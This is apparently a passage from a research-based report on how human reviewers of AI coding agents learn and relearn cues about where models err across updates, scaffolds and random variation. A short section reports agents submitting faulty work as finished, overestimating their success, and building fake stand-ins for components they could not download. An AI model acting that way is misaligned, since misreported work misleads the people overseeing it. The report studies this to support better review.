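Results vary between runs even when nobody changes the model, scaffold or prompt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 coding runs from three models in two scaffolds. The pass rate on the same tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. It varied even at a *temperature* of zero, a setting meant to make the model always choose the most likely next token.

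A model's score on a single task can vary much more from run to run than its average across tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. The paper attributes such swings to small differences in decisive choices, such as which application the agent opens first, that change the rest of the run.

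Randomness makes each failure less informative to a reviewer. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed about 17% of Liu and Han's 445 tasks in each run, and a rerun changed the result on about 7% of the tasks. Roughly half of those changes were from fail to pass, so about a fifth of the failures would have been successes on another try. A reviewer who studies one of these failures may find a convincing explanation in the task's difficulty when the failure was due to chance. The assembly-line experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that this matters, since people learned much less about an AI's weak spots when it also made random errors elsewhere.

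Chance also limits how accurate any cue based on the task can be. A reviewer who knew each task's exact chance of passing, *p*, and always predicted the likelier outcome would still be wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. That probability is at least *p*(1 − *p*), which is half the task's rerun flip rate. At a flip rate of 7%, this reviewer would mispredict at least 3.5% of outcomes, or one for every five failures, and real reviewers will do worse because they know far less.

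The limit does not apply to cues in the output, which can show what happened on this particular run. A reviewer who knows only that a patch involves time zones can conclude that it is risky, but not that it is wrong. If they then see that the code ignores the spring clock change, they know this patch is wrong, even if the system would have got it right on another try.

Finally, a reviewer can mistake chance for the effect of an update. Suppose two successive versions each get 20% of time-zone patches wrong, and the reviewer learns the outcome of 45 patches from each. Each version will average nine failures, but the two counts will differ by five or more almost a quarter of the time. A reviewer who saw 12 failures from the old version and 7 from the new one could easily conclude that the update had improved time-zone code, and start to skim those patches.

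Researchers can make the same mistake with much more data. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 percentage points apart. In the second run, OpenCode was ahead by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. If Liu and Han had done only the second run, they would have reported a difference between the scaffolds.

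Chance can also hide real improvements. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights, repeating the task 52 times for each pairing of agent and model. A larger model produced better programs on average, but the difference was smaller than the typical variation between identical runs. When they compared one run of each model, the smaller model did better 28% of the time.

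## What happens when a learned cue stops holding

An update that changes where an AI makes errors does harm only if the people checking its output keep acting as they did before. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested whether they do in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), using the assembly-line game in which an AI called Marvin judges objects. After players had learned where Marvin went wrong, the researchers replaced it with a more accurate version. Some of these players then scored lower than people who kept the original Marvin throughout.

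### An update halfway through a game

The game lasted 150 rounds. Players again earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for computing the answer. Marvin started out 80% accurate and was wrong on every object with a particular pair of visible features, such as being blue and square.

At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%, but which objects it got wrong depended on the group. One group's error boundary stayed the same. A second group's boundary narrowed, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, and the update introduced no new errors. The third group's new boundary included objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly.

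Scores rose after the update that introduced no new errors. Players whose update introduced new errors scored lower than people with no update, even though their Marvin was now right more often. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to players having to relearn the boundary. The new boundary was also more complicated, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it went from two features to three for the players whose scores rose as well.

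Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, a summary by members of the team, also describes a drop in performance after round 75. The workshop paper shows the results in a graph and does not state how many people played. The paper is therefore weaker evidence for the size of the effect than for the claim that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse.

### The cost of following an old rule

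We can use the pay scheme to calculate how bad an update could be for a player who didn't adapt. These calculations are an illustration, not results from the experiment.

A player who knows the first boundary perfectly accepts the 80% of verdicts that are right and computes the rest, earning 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round on average. Marvin's accuracy then rises to 85%. In the worst case, all of its remaining errors fall on objects that the player trusts it to judge. The player still accepts 80% of the verdicts, but these now consist of 65% that are right and 15% that are wrong:

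*0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round*

A newcomer who accepted every verdict would earn 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1.0 cent. The experienced player would do better to ignore what they had learned and accept every verdict too.

Few real updates would be this unlucky. Each error on a trusted object costs the player 20 cents, by turning a gain of 4 cents into a loss of 16. If *s* is the share of Marvin's remaining errors that fall on trusted objects, a player using the old rule earns 3.2 − 3*s* cents a round. When half of the errors do, the player earns 1.7 cents, about half as much as before but still more than the newcomer. Using the old rule becomes worse than accepting everything only when *s* is above about 73%.

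### Errors where nobody looks

Players in the game had an advantage that most reviewers lack, because they lost 16 cents as soon as they accepted a wrong verdict. A reviewer who accepts a faulty patch may see nothing wrong for weeks.

In the invented update, errors moved from time-zone code to currency code. The reviewer still reads only the time-zone patches closely and now finds a quarter as many errors in them, which is a sign that the cue is out of date. Meanwhile, 35% of currency patches are wrong, up from 5%, but the reviewer skims and accepts them. A reviewer can therefore discover during the review that a check is needless, but not that trust is misplaced, because the reviewer isn't checking the trusted patches.

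The system makes as many errors as before, but the reviewer misses more of them, so the drop in errors found would look like a big improvement in the reviewer's own records. A reviewer who believed this might start skimming the time-zone patches too.

Both discoveries take time. Of 15 patches a day, the reviewer closely reads 1.5 that involve time zones. By the exact test used earlier, they need 30 of these, or 20 working days, to tell that the error rate has dropped from 20% to 5%. Two or fewer errors in the 30 count as a drop.

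The reviewer learns of the currency errors only through failed tests, bug reports or colleagues. If half of the errors are eventually found, each after 20 working days, the reviewer will hear of the first one about 24 working days after the update, on average. By then they will have accepted 12 or 13 faulty currency patches.

In the game, by contrast, computing an answer earned nothing whether Marvin was right or wrong, so players could tell from their scores when they had wrongly trusted Marvin, but not when they had checked needlessly. They got prompt feedback on the mistakes that hurt their scores most, so reviewers may well take longer to adjust than players did. However, a reviewer who reads a patch closely can use their own expertise to see that it is wrong, which no player could do.

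Lu and Yin found that people who get little feedback on an AI's performance fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on the AI too much or too little (cited in Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026, *The Belief Update Gate*).

### Noticing that something has changed

Even when reviewers get evidence of a change, they have to decide how seriously to take it. Psychologists have studied this kind of decision without any AI. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) showed people coloured balls drawn from one of two urns, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. The draws began with the red urn, but before each draw a permanent switch to the blue urn had a fixed chance of happening. Participants knew that chance and the mix of colours in each urn.

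In one of the experiments, 50 students predicted the colour of each ball before they saw it and earned 9 cents for every correct prediction. The best strategy was to start predicting blue once the switch was more likely than not to have happened. When the urns were very different (90% red and 10% red) and the chance of a switch before each draw was 20%, the students waited too long. On average, they first predicted blue when the probability that the switch had happened was already 90%. When the urns were similar (60% and 40% red) and the chance of a switch was only 2.5%, they first predicted blue too early, when that probability was 11%.

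Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*. People respond mainly to the balls they see, and give too little weight to how informative each ball is and how often changes happen. They therefore tend to underreact when changes are common and the evidence is clear, and to overreact when changes are rare and the evidence is weak. The same pattern appeared in two further experiments, in which 40 and 32 people estimated the probability of a switch. Practice reduced the neglect a little at first but did not remove it. Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) also say that earlier research supports the idea.

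A reviewer has to consider the same two things. Suppose that ten time-zone patches in a row are fine after an update. That would happen 11% of the time if the error rate were still 20%, and 60% of the time if it had dropped to 5%. If the reviewer has reason to think that half of all updates destroy the cue in this way, then by Bayes' rule there is an 85% chance that this one did. If only one update in ten does so, the chance is 38%, and the reviewer should probably keep using the cue. Someone prone to system neglect would react too similarly to both cases. Reviewers are also worse off than the students, because nobody can tell them how often updates destroy cues.

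A single good time-zone patch is very weak evidence that the error rate has fallen. It is only about 1.2 times as likely at the lower error rate as at the higher one. Even in Massey and Wu's least informative condition, a blue ball was 1.5 times as likely to come from the blue urn as from the other. The reviewer also sees nearly 70 time-zone patches in nine weeks, so changes are rare compared with the number of patches. People tended to overreact under these conditions, and a reviewer who did the same would give up a good cue after a lucky run.

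A faulty currency patch is much stronger evidence, because it is seven times as likely at an error rate of 35% as at 5%. People in the experiments gave strong evidence like this too little weight, so a reviewer might dismiss the first few currency bugs as bad luck.

*Learning in a changing environment* (Speekenbrink and Shanks, 2010) is closer to the reviewer's task of judging cues in a patch than the simpler task of drawing balls from an urn. In its three experiments, the relationships between several cues and an outcome changed over time. Participants responded to both abrupt and gradual changes, and had good insight into what they had learned. They did not seem to handle the two kinds of change in fundamentally different ways.

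*Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, a more recent paper, did find a difference between sudden and gradual change. When the environment changed in sudden jumps, people revised their estimates much faster for a while after a large surprise. When it drifted gradually, they gave large and small surprises more equal weight. Both responses are sensible, and a reviewer may need both, since a new model is more like a jump, while a scaffold with several small releases a week may be more like a drift. Reviewers would benefit from adapting in this way, but they can do so only if they know which kind of change they are facing.

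### Silent updates and announced ones

People may fail to notice even a large change in an AI system. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to look through face-recognition results for other photographs of the person in an American Civil War portrait. Each person did eight searches, and each search randomly used either a Microsoft model from 2017 or a more accurate one from 2021. After every search except the first, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

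Participants were right about whether the model had changed 49% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They said it had changed 57% of the time when it had and 62% of the time when it had not. Yet the models were easy to tell apart, since the old one returned an average of 378 faces per search and the new one 20, and participants could see both result counts when they answered. They relied mostly on how accurate the results seemed, which presumably depended on the portrait as well as the model.

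Participants nevertheless behaved differently with the new model. They spent about 17 seconds less on each search, scrolled through about 12 fewer faces and found 63% of the correct matches in the results, compared with 56% for the old model. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to their behavior. So people can adapt to an update without noticing it, at least when the output leads them to. A shorter list of faces takes less time to search, but a currency bug in a tidy patch gives a reviewer no reason to work differently.

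Announcing an update does not ensure that people understand what changed. Mohanty and colleagues also had ten regular users of a photo-identification website keep diaries for two weeks. The users knew a new model was available and could switch between it and the old one. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and a combination of both for 19.

The users' theories about the models were inconsistent. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another preferred the old one because it seemed to consider a wider range of features. One suspected that the new model was reading text in the pictures. Another thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time. With only ten users, the study can't show how common such mistakes are, but a reviewer could easily turn such a theory into a cue.

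An update can also change how much people say they trust a system without changing how they use it. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had people judge, with an AI's advice, whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default. Partway through, they updated the AI so that its explanations changed but its recommendations did not. Participants noticed the new explanations but showed no reliable change in how often they followed the advice. In the loan task, where people had some prior knowledge, their stated trust rose or fell depending on how well the new explanations agreed with their existing beliefs. A reviewer might feel more confident in a version whose explanations sound right, even if it makes the same errors as the last one.

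People may also accept updates that make a system worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people watched a software agent collect coloured balls on a grid and corrected its mistakes. The researchers then updated the agent and warned participants that an update could make it better or worse. Most participants could compare the old and new agents and choose which to keep.

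Some participants saw the two agents on the same grid they had just given corrections for. When the update had made the agent worse on average across 18 grids, these participants chose the better agent only 42% of the time. Participants who saw a grid that brought out the differences between the agents chose correctly 73% of the time.

The 42% figure does not show that people blindly trust updates, because an agent that was worse overall could still have been better on the grid they saw. But reviewers could easily be misled in the same way. If a new version succeeds at a task the old one failed, the reviewer learns that the update fixed one error, but learns very little about where the new version makes errors of its own.

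Even prompt feedback often fails to change people's opinions of an AI. In their new paper, Biswas and colleagues reanalysed their experiment on grammar, trips and pictures, in which people had on average revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy only about half as far as they should have. The average was low because people left their estimates unchanged after 67% of the 7,200 trials. When they did revise an estimate, they moved it almost as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

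People were more likely to revise their estimates of the AI's accuracy after a surprising result, and less likely to if they already thought highly of the AI. Some never changed their estimate within a task. Their estimates were off by about 30 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task, while the other participants' average error fell from about 31 points to 21.

The AI did not change during this experiment, so the results show how people respond to feedback in general, not to an update. Some estimates may also have stayed the same because of rounding, since a person who thinks in multiples of ten won't report a shift of three points. But if reviewers behave the same way, some members of a team could have adjusted to a new version while others still check for the old version's errors.

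### Relearning before the next update

People can recover from such changes. The players in Bansal and colleagues' game partly recovered, and their scores levelled off again after the disruption. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* reports that 96 people tracked frequently changing probabilities well. Their estimates correlated at 0.80 with the best possible estimates from the same observations. Expertise may help too, since Wang and Yin cite research in which people who knew the subject well adjusted their trust as they watched an AI's performance change.

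Disruption might even speed up learning. In *The onset of uncertainty facilitates the learning of new associations*, people who suddenly encountered uncertainty learned the meanings of new cues faster than people who had faced constant uncertainty, and began to pay more attention to the cues. This could help a reviewer after an update that causes obvious surprises, but probably not after one whose errors go unnoticed.

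How much an update costs therefore depends on how long relearning takes compared with how long the version lasts. The table shows this for the game, again in the worst case, where all the new version's errors fall on objects that the player trusts Marvin to judge. It assumes that the player follows the old rule for 45 rounds, roughly how long the worker in the earlier experiment took to learn a boundary, and then knows the new one perfectly. The last column shows how many rounds the new version has to last before the player's total earnings catch up with what they would have made without an update, at 3.2 cents a round.

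| Marvin's new accuracy | Cents a round with the old rule | Cents a round accepting everything | Cents a round knowing the new boundary | Rounds needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 720 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 270 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 120 |

With the experiment's 5-point improvement, the player would need 720 rounds, almost ten times as many as the game had left. If their earnings rose steadily during the 45 rounds instead of jumping at the end, the figures in the last column would halve, but 360 rounds would still be far too many. A larger improvement greatly reduces the number of rounds needed, because the new version makes fewer errors while the player is relearning and earns them more afterwards.

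A series of small updates could therefore be worse for reviewers than one big update, but only if each small update moves many errors. Few errors moved between the two Gemini Flash versions released 20 days apart.

Suppose a colleague mentions trouble with currency code soon after the update, so the patch reviewer already suspects the right feature. The reviewer needs 12 currency patches with known outcomes to tell a 35% error rate from 5% by the exact test, if three or more failures count as a pattern. They see 1.5 currency patches a day and learn the outcomes of half of them, so collecting 12 cases takes 16 working days. If each outcome takes another 20 working days to arrive, the reviewer confirms the new cue on day 36.

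A version that lasts nine weeks is in use for 45 working days, which leaves the reviewer nine days to use what they have learned. With immediate outcomes they would have 29 days. If the version lasts only three weeks, it is replaced before they finish learning, even with immediate outcomes.

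## Which cues carry over to the next version

There is a good case that much of reviewers' experience still applies after an update, which would leave them less to relearn. Some work is error-prone whoever does it. If a request doesn't say how a program should treat an empty file, both the old and new versions have to guess. Language models also learn in broadly similar ways from much of the same text, so they probably share weaknesses. On this view, reviewers have mostly learned about the work and about language models in general, and an update changes only the details.

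### Four kinds of cue

How well a cue survives depends on what it tracks.

| What the cue tracks | Example | After a new model | After a new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | The request leaves out a requirement, or no test can check the result | Should hold | Should hold |
| Language models in general | The output cites a source that doesn't exist, or claims success without evidence | Should hold, perhaps more weakly | Should hold |
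| One scaffold | Long runs stop when the context window is full | Should hold if the scaffold stays the same | May fail |
| One version | The model calls almost every number prime | May fail | Should hold |

A reviewer who has worked with only one version often can't tell these kinds of cue apart. Clock changes confuse human programmers too, which suggests that the time-zone cue depends on the task. But the 20% error rate is for one version in one scaffold. Checking whether the cue holds for several models is the best way to find out. Researchers have rarely tested cues like this, but they have often given several models the same tasks.

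### How much depends on the task

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7%, the scaffold 0.3%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold 0.4%. The other 65% was unexplained.

The task therefore mattered about twelve times as much as the model, which seems to suggest that cues carry over between versions. But the model's 2.7% covers only differences in overall pass rate, and models with similar pass rates can fail very different tasks. Differences in which tasks each model fails are part of the remaining 65%. Each model attempted each task only once in each scaffold, and Dan and colleagues did not separate these differences from chance.

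The task's share of the variance is also somewhat inflated. With only nine runs per task, some tasks would look harder than others by chance, so the task would appear to explain about 11% of the variance even if all tasks were equally hard. A standard correction lowers its share from 32% to about 24%.

An earlier failure is still a strong warning. GLM-5.3 failed 28 tasks in the scaffold mini-swe-agent and 22 in Pi, including 7 in both. A task it failed in mini-swe-agent therefore had a 25% chance of failing in Pi, compared with 2.4% for a task it passed. But three-quarters of the mini-swe-agent failures did not recur in Pi, even though the model was the same.

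Models from different makers are only a stand-in for successive versions. A maker probably reuses data and methods from one version to the next, so successive versions may share more errors than these three models do. But makers also try to fix the weaknesses users complain about, and those are likely the ones reviewers have learned to spot.

### Failures at the same request

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested whether failures stay in the same place when the scaffold changes. They built chains of 20 programming requests, each starting from the code the agent left after the previous one, and checked every step with hidden tests. Four models attempted 58 chains in mini-swe-agent and in three other scaffolds.

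In 264 comparisons, a model failed the same chain in both mini-swe-agent and another scaffold. In 139 of them (53%), it first failed at the same request in both scaffolds. If every request were equally hard, about 5% would match by chance. Much of what a reviewer knows about where a model fails should therefore still apply when the scaffold changes.

Different models also tended to fail the same chains. In the main test of ten models on 280 chains, all ten failed 16% of the chains on the first attempt, and all ten completed another 16%. If the failures were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one chain in each group. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that stronger models complete the same requests as weaker ones, plus more of the difficult ones. This result is more encouraging than the negative flip rates of the small models described earlier, and it comes from recent systems, including three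 successive versions of Claude Opus.

Their results also make it possible to follow one cue, an unrepaired fault in the code the agent is building on, through several versions. The table shows how often each model failed a request, depending on how many earlier requests were still failing.

| Model | None | One | Three or more | One compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.3% | 15.8% | 33.5% | 1.7 times |
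| Claude Opus 5 | 4.2% | 7.8% | 38.9% | 1.9 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.9% | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.7% | 13.0% | 30.1% | 1.7 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.3% | 13.9% | 29.7% | 2.2 times |

Opus's failure rate on code with no earlier faults fell by more than half in the four months between versions 4.8 and 5.5, but one earlier fault still made failure nearly twice as likely. An earlier fault therefore remained a useful cue, but a reviewer who remembered the old rates would have been too suspicious of the new version, because Opus 5.5 failed less often with one earlier fault than Opus 4.8 did with none.

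The effect arises partly because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder, but this doesn't make the cue any worse at predicting errors. A more serious limitation is that the researchers found these faults with hidden tests, whereas a reviewer can use the cue only when someone has noticed the earlier fault.

### Requests that leave something out

Incomplete instructions can cause every model to fail the same task. When Dan and colleagues cleaned up their benchmark, they found that 141 of its 731 tasks had tests that depended mainly on something the instructions never mentioned. One task was to list the applications on a Mac. For an application with an unreadable name, the correct answer in the hidden test was "Sample", but the instructions didn't tell the agent to remove the ending from "Sample.app". None of the five systems solved this task until engineers added the rule to the instructions,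 and then all five did.

The same thing happened more widely. Every system tried had previously failed 18 of the 27 tasks whose instructions the engineers repaired. With the new instructions, all the frontier systems solved 15. A newer model may guess the usual intention more often or ask about it, but it can't reliably guess a requirement that nobody wrote down. Reviewers can use this cue well because they often know what the requester wanted.

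Work that nobody can test is also risky, because agents repair more of their mistakes when they are told something is wrong. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the ten models repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests by the next request when nobody told them anything was wrong, and 28% to 60% after a single message that verification had failed. A fault that no test can detect never triggers such a message, so it is more likely to reach the reviewer, whichever version made it.

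### Tasks that people find easy

Reviewers may also judge risk by how hard they would find a task themselves, and this has some value. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems about finding the most likely explanation. People were right 85% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models solved, but only 49% on problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that models were better at predicting the results of scientific experiments when human experts considered the prediction more feasible.

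Other studies found a weaker relationship. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on deliberately confusing code. How hard a task was for people correlated at 0.30 to 0.47 with how hard it was for models trained to reason, but there was almost no correlation for other models. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about the physics in videos, the correlation was 0.38, so human difficulty explained only about 14% of the variation in difficulty for the models.

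*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before it answers contains information about how likely it is to succeed. The difficulty reflected in that activity is specific to the model, differs from human judgments and changes with the settings used to run the model. A reviewer's sense of difficulty is therefore a reasonable first guess with a new version, but it doesn't replace learning about that version.

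Older research gives stronger reason to distrust answers to easy tasks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models made more errors on tasks that people expected to be hard, but they also failed at some very easy ones. For example, a model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail at "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on tasks of medium and high difficulty. Later models also gave plausible wrong answers where earlier ones had often avoided answering, so a reviewer who treated evasive answers as a warning would have gradually lost that cue.

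Today's models are far better at arithmetic, but some have still failed at tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. These results date from July 2026, and newer versions may do better. A reviewer who trusted the models on tasks that are easy for people would have accepted many wrong answers. Having learned to distrust any model's counting in pictures would have been useful with all six.

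People also tend to read too much into a model's successes. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They used 18,972 such cases to train a program to predict people's beliefs, then compared its predictions with the actual answers of eight models. In one example, people who saw Llama 2 answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do simple arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong.

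Vafa and colleagues scored each prediction as

*y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)*

where *y* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, *b* is the person's belief that it would be right, and *α* is the importance of anticipating a wrong answer. They then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. When right and wrong answers mattered equally (*α* = 1), people's beliefs matched GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.57. When wrong answers mattered 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last. Its score was 0.379, however, and the other models' scores ranged only from 0.381 to 0.392, so this is weak evidence that better models mislead people more.

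Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with current models. The survey was also a harsher test than most reviewers face, because participants saw only one answer before revising their estimate. But the arithmetic example is a reason not to assume that a new version can handle one kind of patch because it succeeded with a related kind.

### Errors that language models share

If a new version makes the same mistakes as earlier versions, a reviewer who has learned to recognise those mistakes can still spot them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more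 often, which suggests that successive versions would too. More accurate models also made more similar errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring how far models agree beyond chance:

*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

In a simple version of the similarity measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions by chance, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agreed on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure also accounts for whether the models give the same wrong answer and how much probability they assign to each option. Across 130 models, the more accurate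 ones were more similar to other developers' models of comparable ability.

Newer results are consistent with this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, and that errors were concentrated in questions about probability and changing scientific knowledge. A lawyer or geneticist who has learned to spot a tempting wrong answer from one model is therefore likely to see it again.

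Different models can err on different questions. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the best single model was right on only 90.5%. Knowing what a mistake looks like may transfer better to the next version than knowing when one will occur.

Agreement between models can also mean that the official answer is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. For six of them, the official answer was incorrect or more than one answer was right. All these studies used multiple-choice questions, which have far fewer possible wrong answers than a programming task does.

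Models also seem to share faults in programming. Cuadron and Gupta used a language model to classify thousands of failures, and for nine of the ten models the most common cause was breaking something the agent had not been asked to change. Dan and colleagues observed that agents sometimes built a fake version of a software component they needed but could not download. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, from three different makers, all did this. It makes sense for a reviewer to keep looking for both faults after an update.

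Unfounded confidence is also widespread. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Llama, GPT and Claude models predicted their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and every model overestimated it. All ten of Cuadron and Gupta's models submitted faulty work as finished. But when an agent reports success after both good and bad work, its reports don't help the reviewer tell them apart, so it is sensible to ignore them, whatever the version. An invented reference is a more useful cue because it is itself an error, and looking it up works equally well with any version.

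The record of a run may contain better cues. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much generated text as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold. Running tests after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success for all three models. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate of a model that otherwise solves 90% of tasks to about 95%.

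However, reviewers may have to relearn how long a normal run is. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent as in Pi, so a run that would be suspiciously long in Pi might be normal in mini-swe-agent. Cuadron and Gupta also found that the tests agents wrote for themselves barely reduced the chance of an undetected fault, so these tests are at most a mildly encouraging sign.

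### Cues tied to a scaffold or a version

Some faults come from the scaffold and can persist when the model changes. In Dan and colleagues' study, the scaffolds Pi and OpenCode gave agents a different copy of Node from the one used for grading (Node runs JavaScript outside a browser). The mismatch spoiled 13 runs across all three models. A reviewer who recognised it could keep using that cue after a model update, until someone fixed the scaffold.

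Other scaffold effects depend on the model, as OpenCode's effect did in Liu and Han's tests. Inkling solved 6 to 8 percentage points fewer tasks in Pi than in the other two scaffolds, while the gaps for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were less than 2 points.

The clearest evidence about cues tied to one version comes from people trying to recognise AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked five experienced users of language models to judge, without feedback, whether articles were written by humans or AI. Their majority verdict was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, even though some came from models that were new to them.

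Three of the five detected at least 90% of the AI articles from every model. The other two relied heavily on cues that stopped working:

- One paid particular attention to words that AI overuses, but did not know which words Claude favoured. Between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this person's detection rate fell from 97% to 80%, and the share of human articles they mistook for AI rose from 0% to 30%.
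- Another took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. This person detected 87% of GPT-4o's articles and all of Claude's, but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, which often wrote informally. When o1-Pro had instructions to sound more human, the figure was zero.

Recognising AI text is not the same as finding errors in it. A reviewer already knows that an AI wrote the patch, and a word or phrase the model often uses can appear in both correct and incorrect work. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, but their results suggest that someone who relies on a single feature of a model's style can lose most of their skill in one update without realising it. The group did well because its members noticed different things, and a team of reviewers might benefit in the same way.

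### What to keep after an update

The evidence best supports keeping warning signs that come from the task, such as an incomplete request, a known fault in the underlying code or a result that nobody can test. Error rates will probably change, but reviewers can reasonably keep checking these cases first. They can also keep looking for invented sources and damage to unrelated code until they have seen enough of the new version's work to know that these errors are now rare.

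If only the model has changed, warnings about the scaffold are worth keeping, although Inkling's results in Pi are a reason to recheck them. Cues based on a version's wording, caveats or polish have the weakest support, so reviewers should treat them as guesses after an update.

Carrying over trust from one version to the next has much less support. Models can fail at tasks that people find easy, and a new version may fail where the old one succeeded. Misplaced trust is also harder to notice than a needless check.

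The time-zone reviewer should therefore keep reading time-zone patches closely at first, because clock changes are difficult for any version. But the habit of skimming everything else, including currency code, is based on the old version's record, so it is the part of the reviewer's experience that most needs rechecking.

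## Ways to keep reviewers' knowledge current

Reviewers need time to recheck their old habits, and they may not have much before the next version arrives. A company can delay the update, or the model's maker can train the new version to avoid errors the old one didn't make. Failing that, someone can tell reviewers what has changed, or let them practise on the new version before they rely on it.

### Staying on one version

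*Pinning* means requesting one version of a model by its full name instead of an alias. For example, gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 always refers to the same model, and OpenAI plans to keep it in the API until April 2027, more than sixteen months after its launch. The alias chat-latest moved to another version on 24 November 2026, and OpenAI says the alias will keep changing.

Some companies that resell models also promise to keep a model available for a fixed time. GitHub (2026) introduced long-term support for models in Copilot, its coding assistant, to give business customers stability for security and safety reviews. The first such model, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out on 5 February 2026 and will stay available until 4 February 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day without this promise, and GitHub announced on 31 July that it would withdraw that model on 1 September.

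GitHub chose GPT-5.3-Codex for long-term support on 18 March, so customers who waited for that decision got ten and a half months of support instead of the promised year. GitHub's *Base and long-term support (LTS) models* counts the year from the day GitHub chooses a model, which would add six weeks, but the announcement gives an end date in February. The promise covers only business and enterprise customers.

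If a model version lasted a year, or about 250 working days, the patch reviewer would have 214 days left to use the currency cue after spending 36 confirming it, compared with only nine on a nine-week version. The reviewer would also have time to learn the time-zone cue at the lower error rates of 4% and 1%, which takes about 183 working days. But someone who reviews one long agent run a day would still see only about 13 time-zone cases with known outcomes in a year, too few to detect even the stronger pattern.

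Pinning the model doesn't keep the scaffold, prompt or tools the same, so the company has to control those separately. It also doesn't stop programmers from using other models. GitHub turns on new models in Copilot automatically unless an administrator has switched this off, and programmers can choose among them. A reviewer whose company has kept GPT-5.3-Codex may therefore receive patches from several other models. An administrator can prevent this by disabling those models, or each patch can be labelled with the model that wrote it so that the reviewer can tell them apart.

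The work can change too. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes how a medical AI system can get worse without any update, for example because a hospital changes its record-keeping software or a celebrity's diagnosis brings in a different mix of patients. Similarly, a company that starts selling abroad will get more, and perhaps harder, currency code from the same pinned model.

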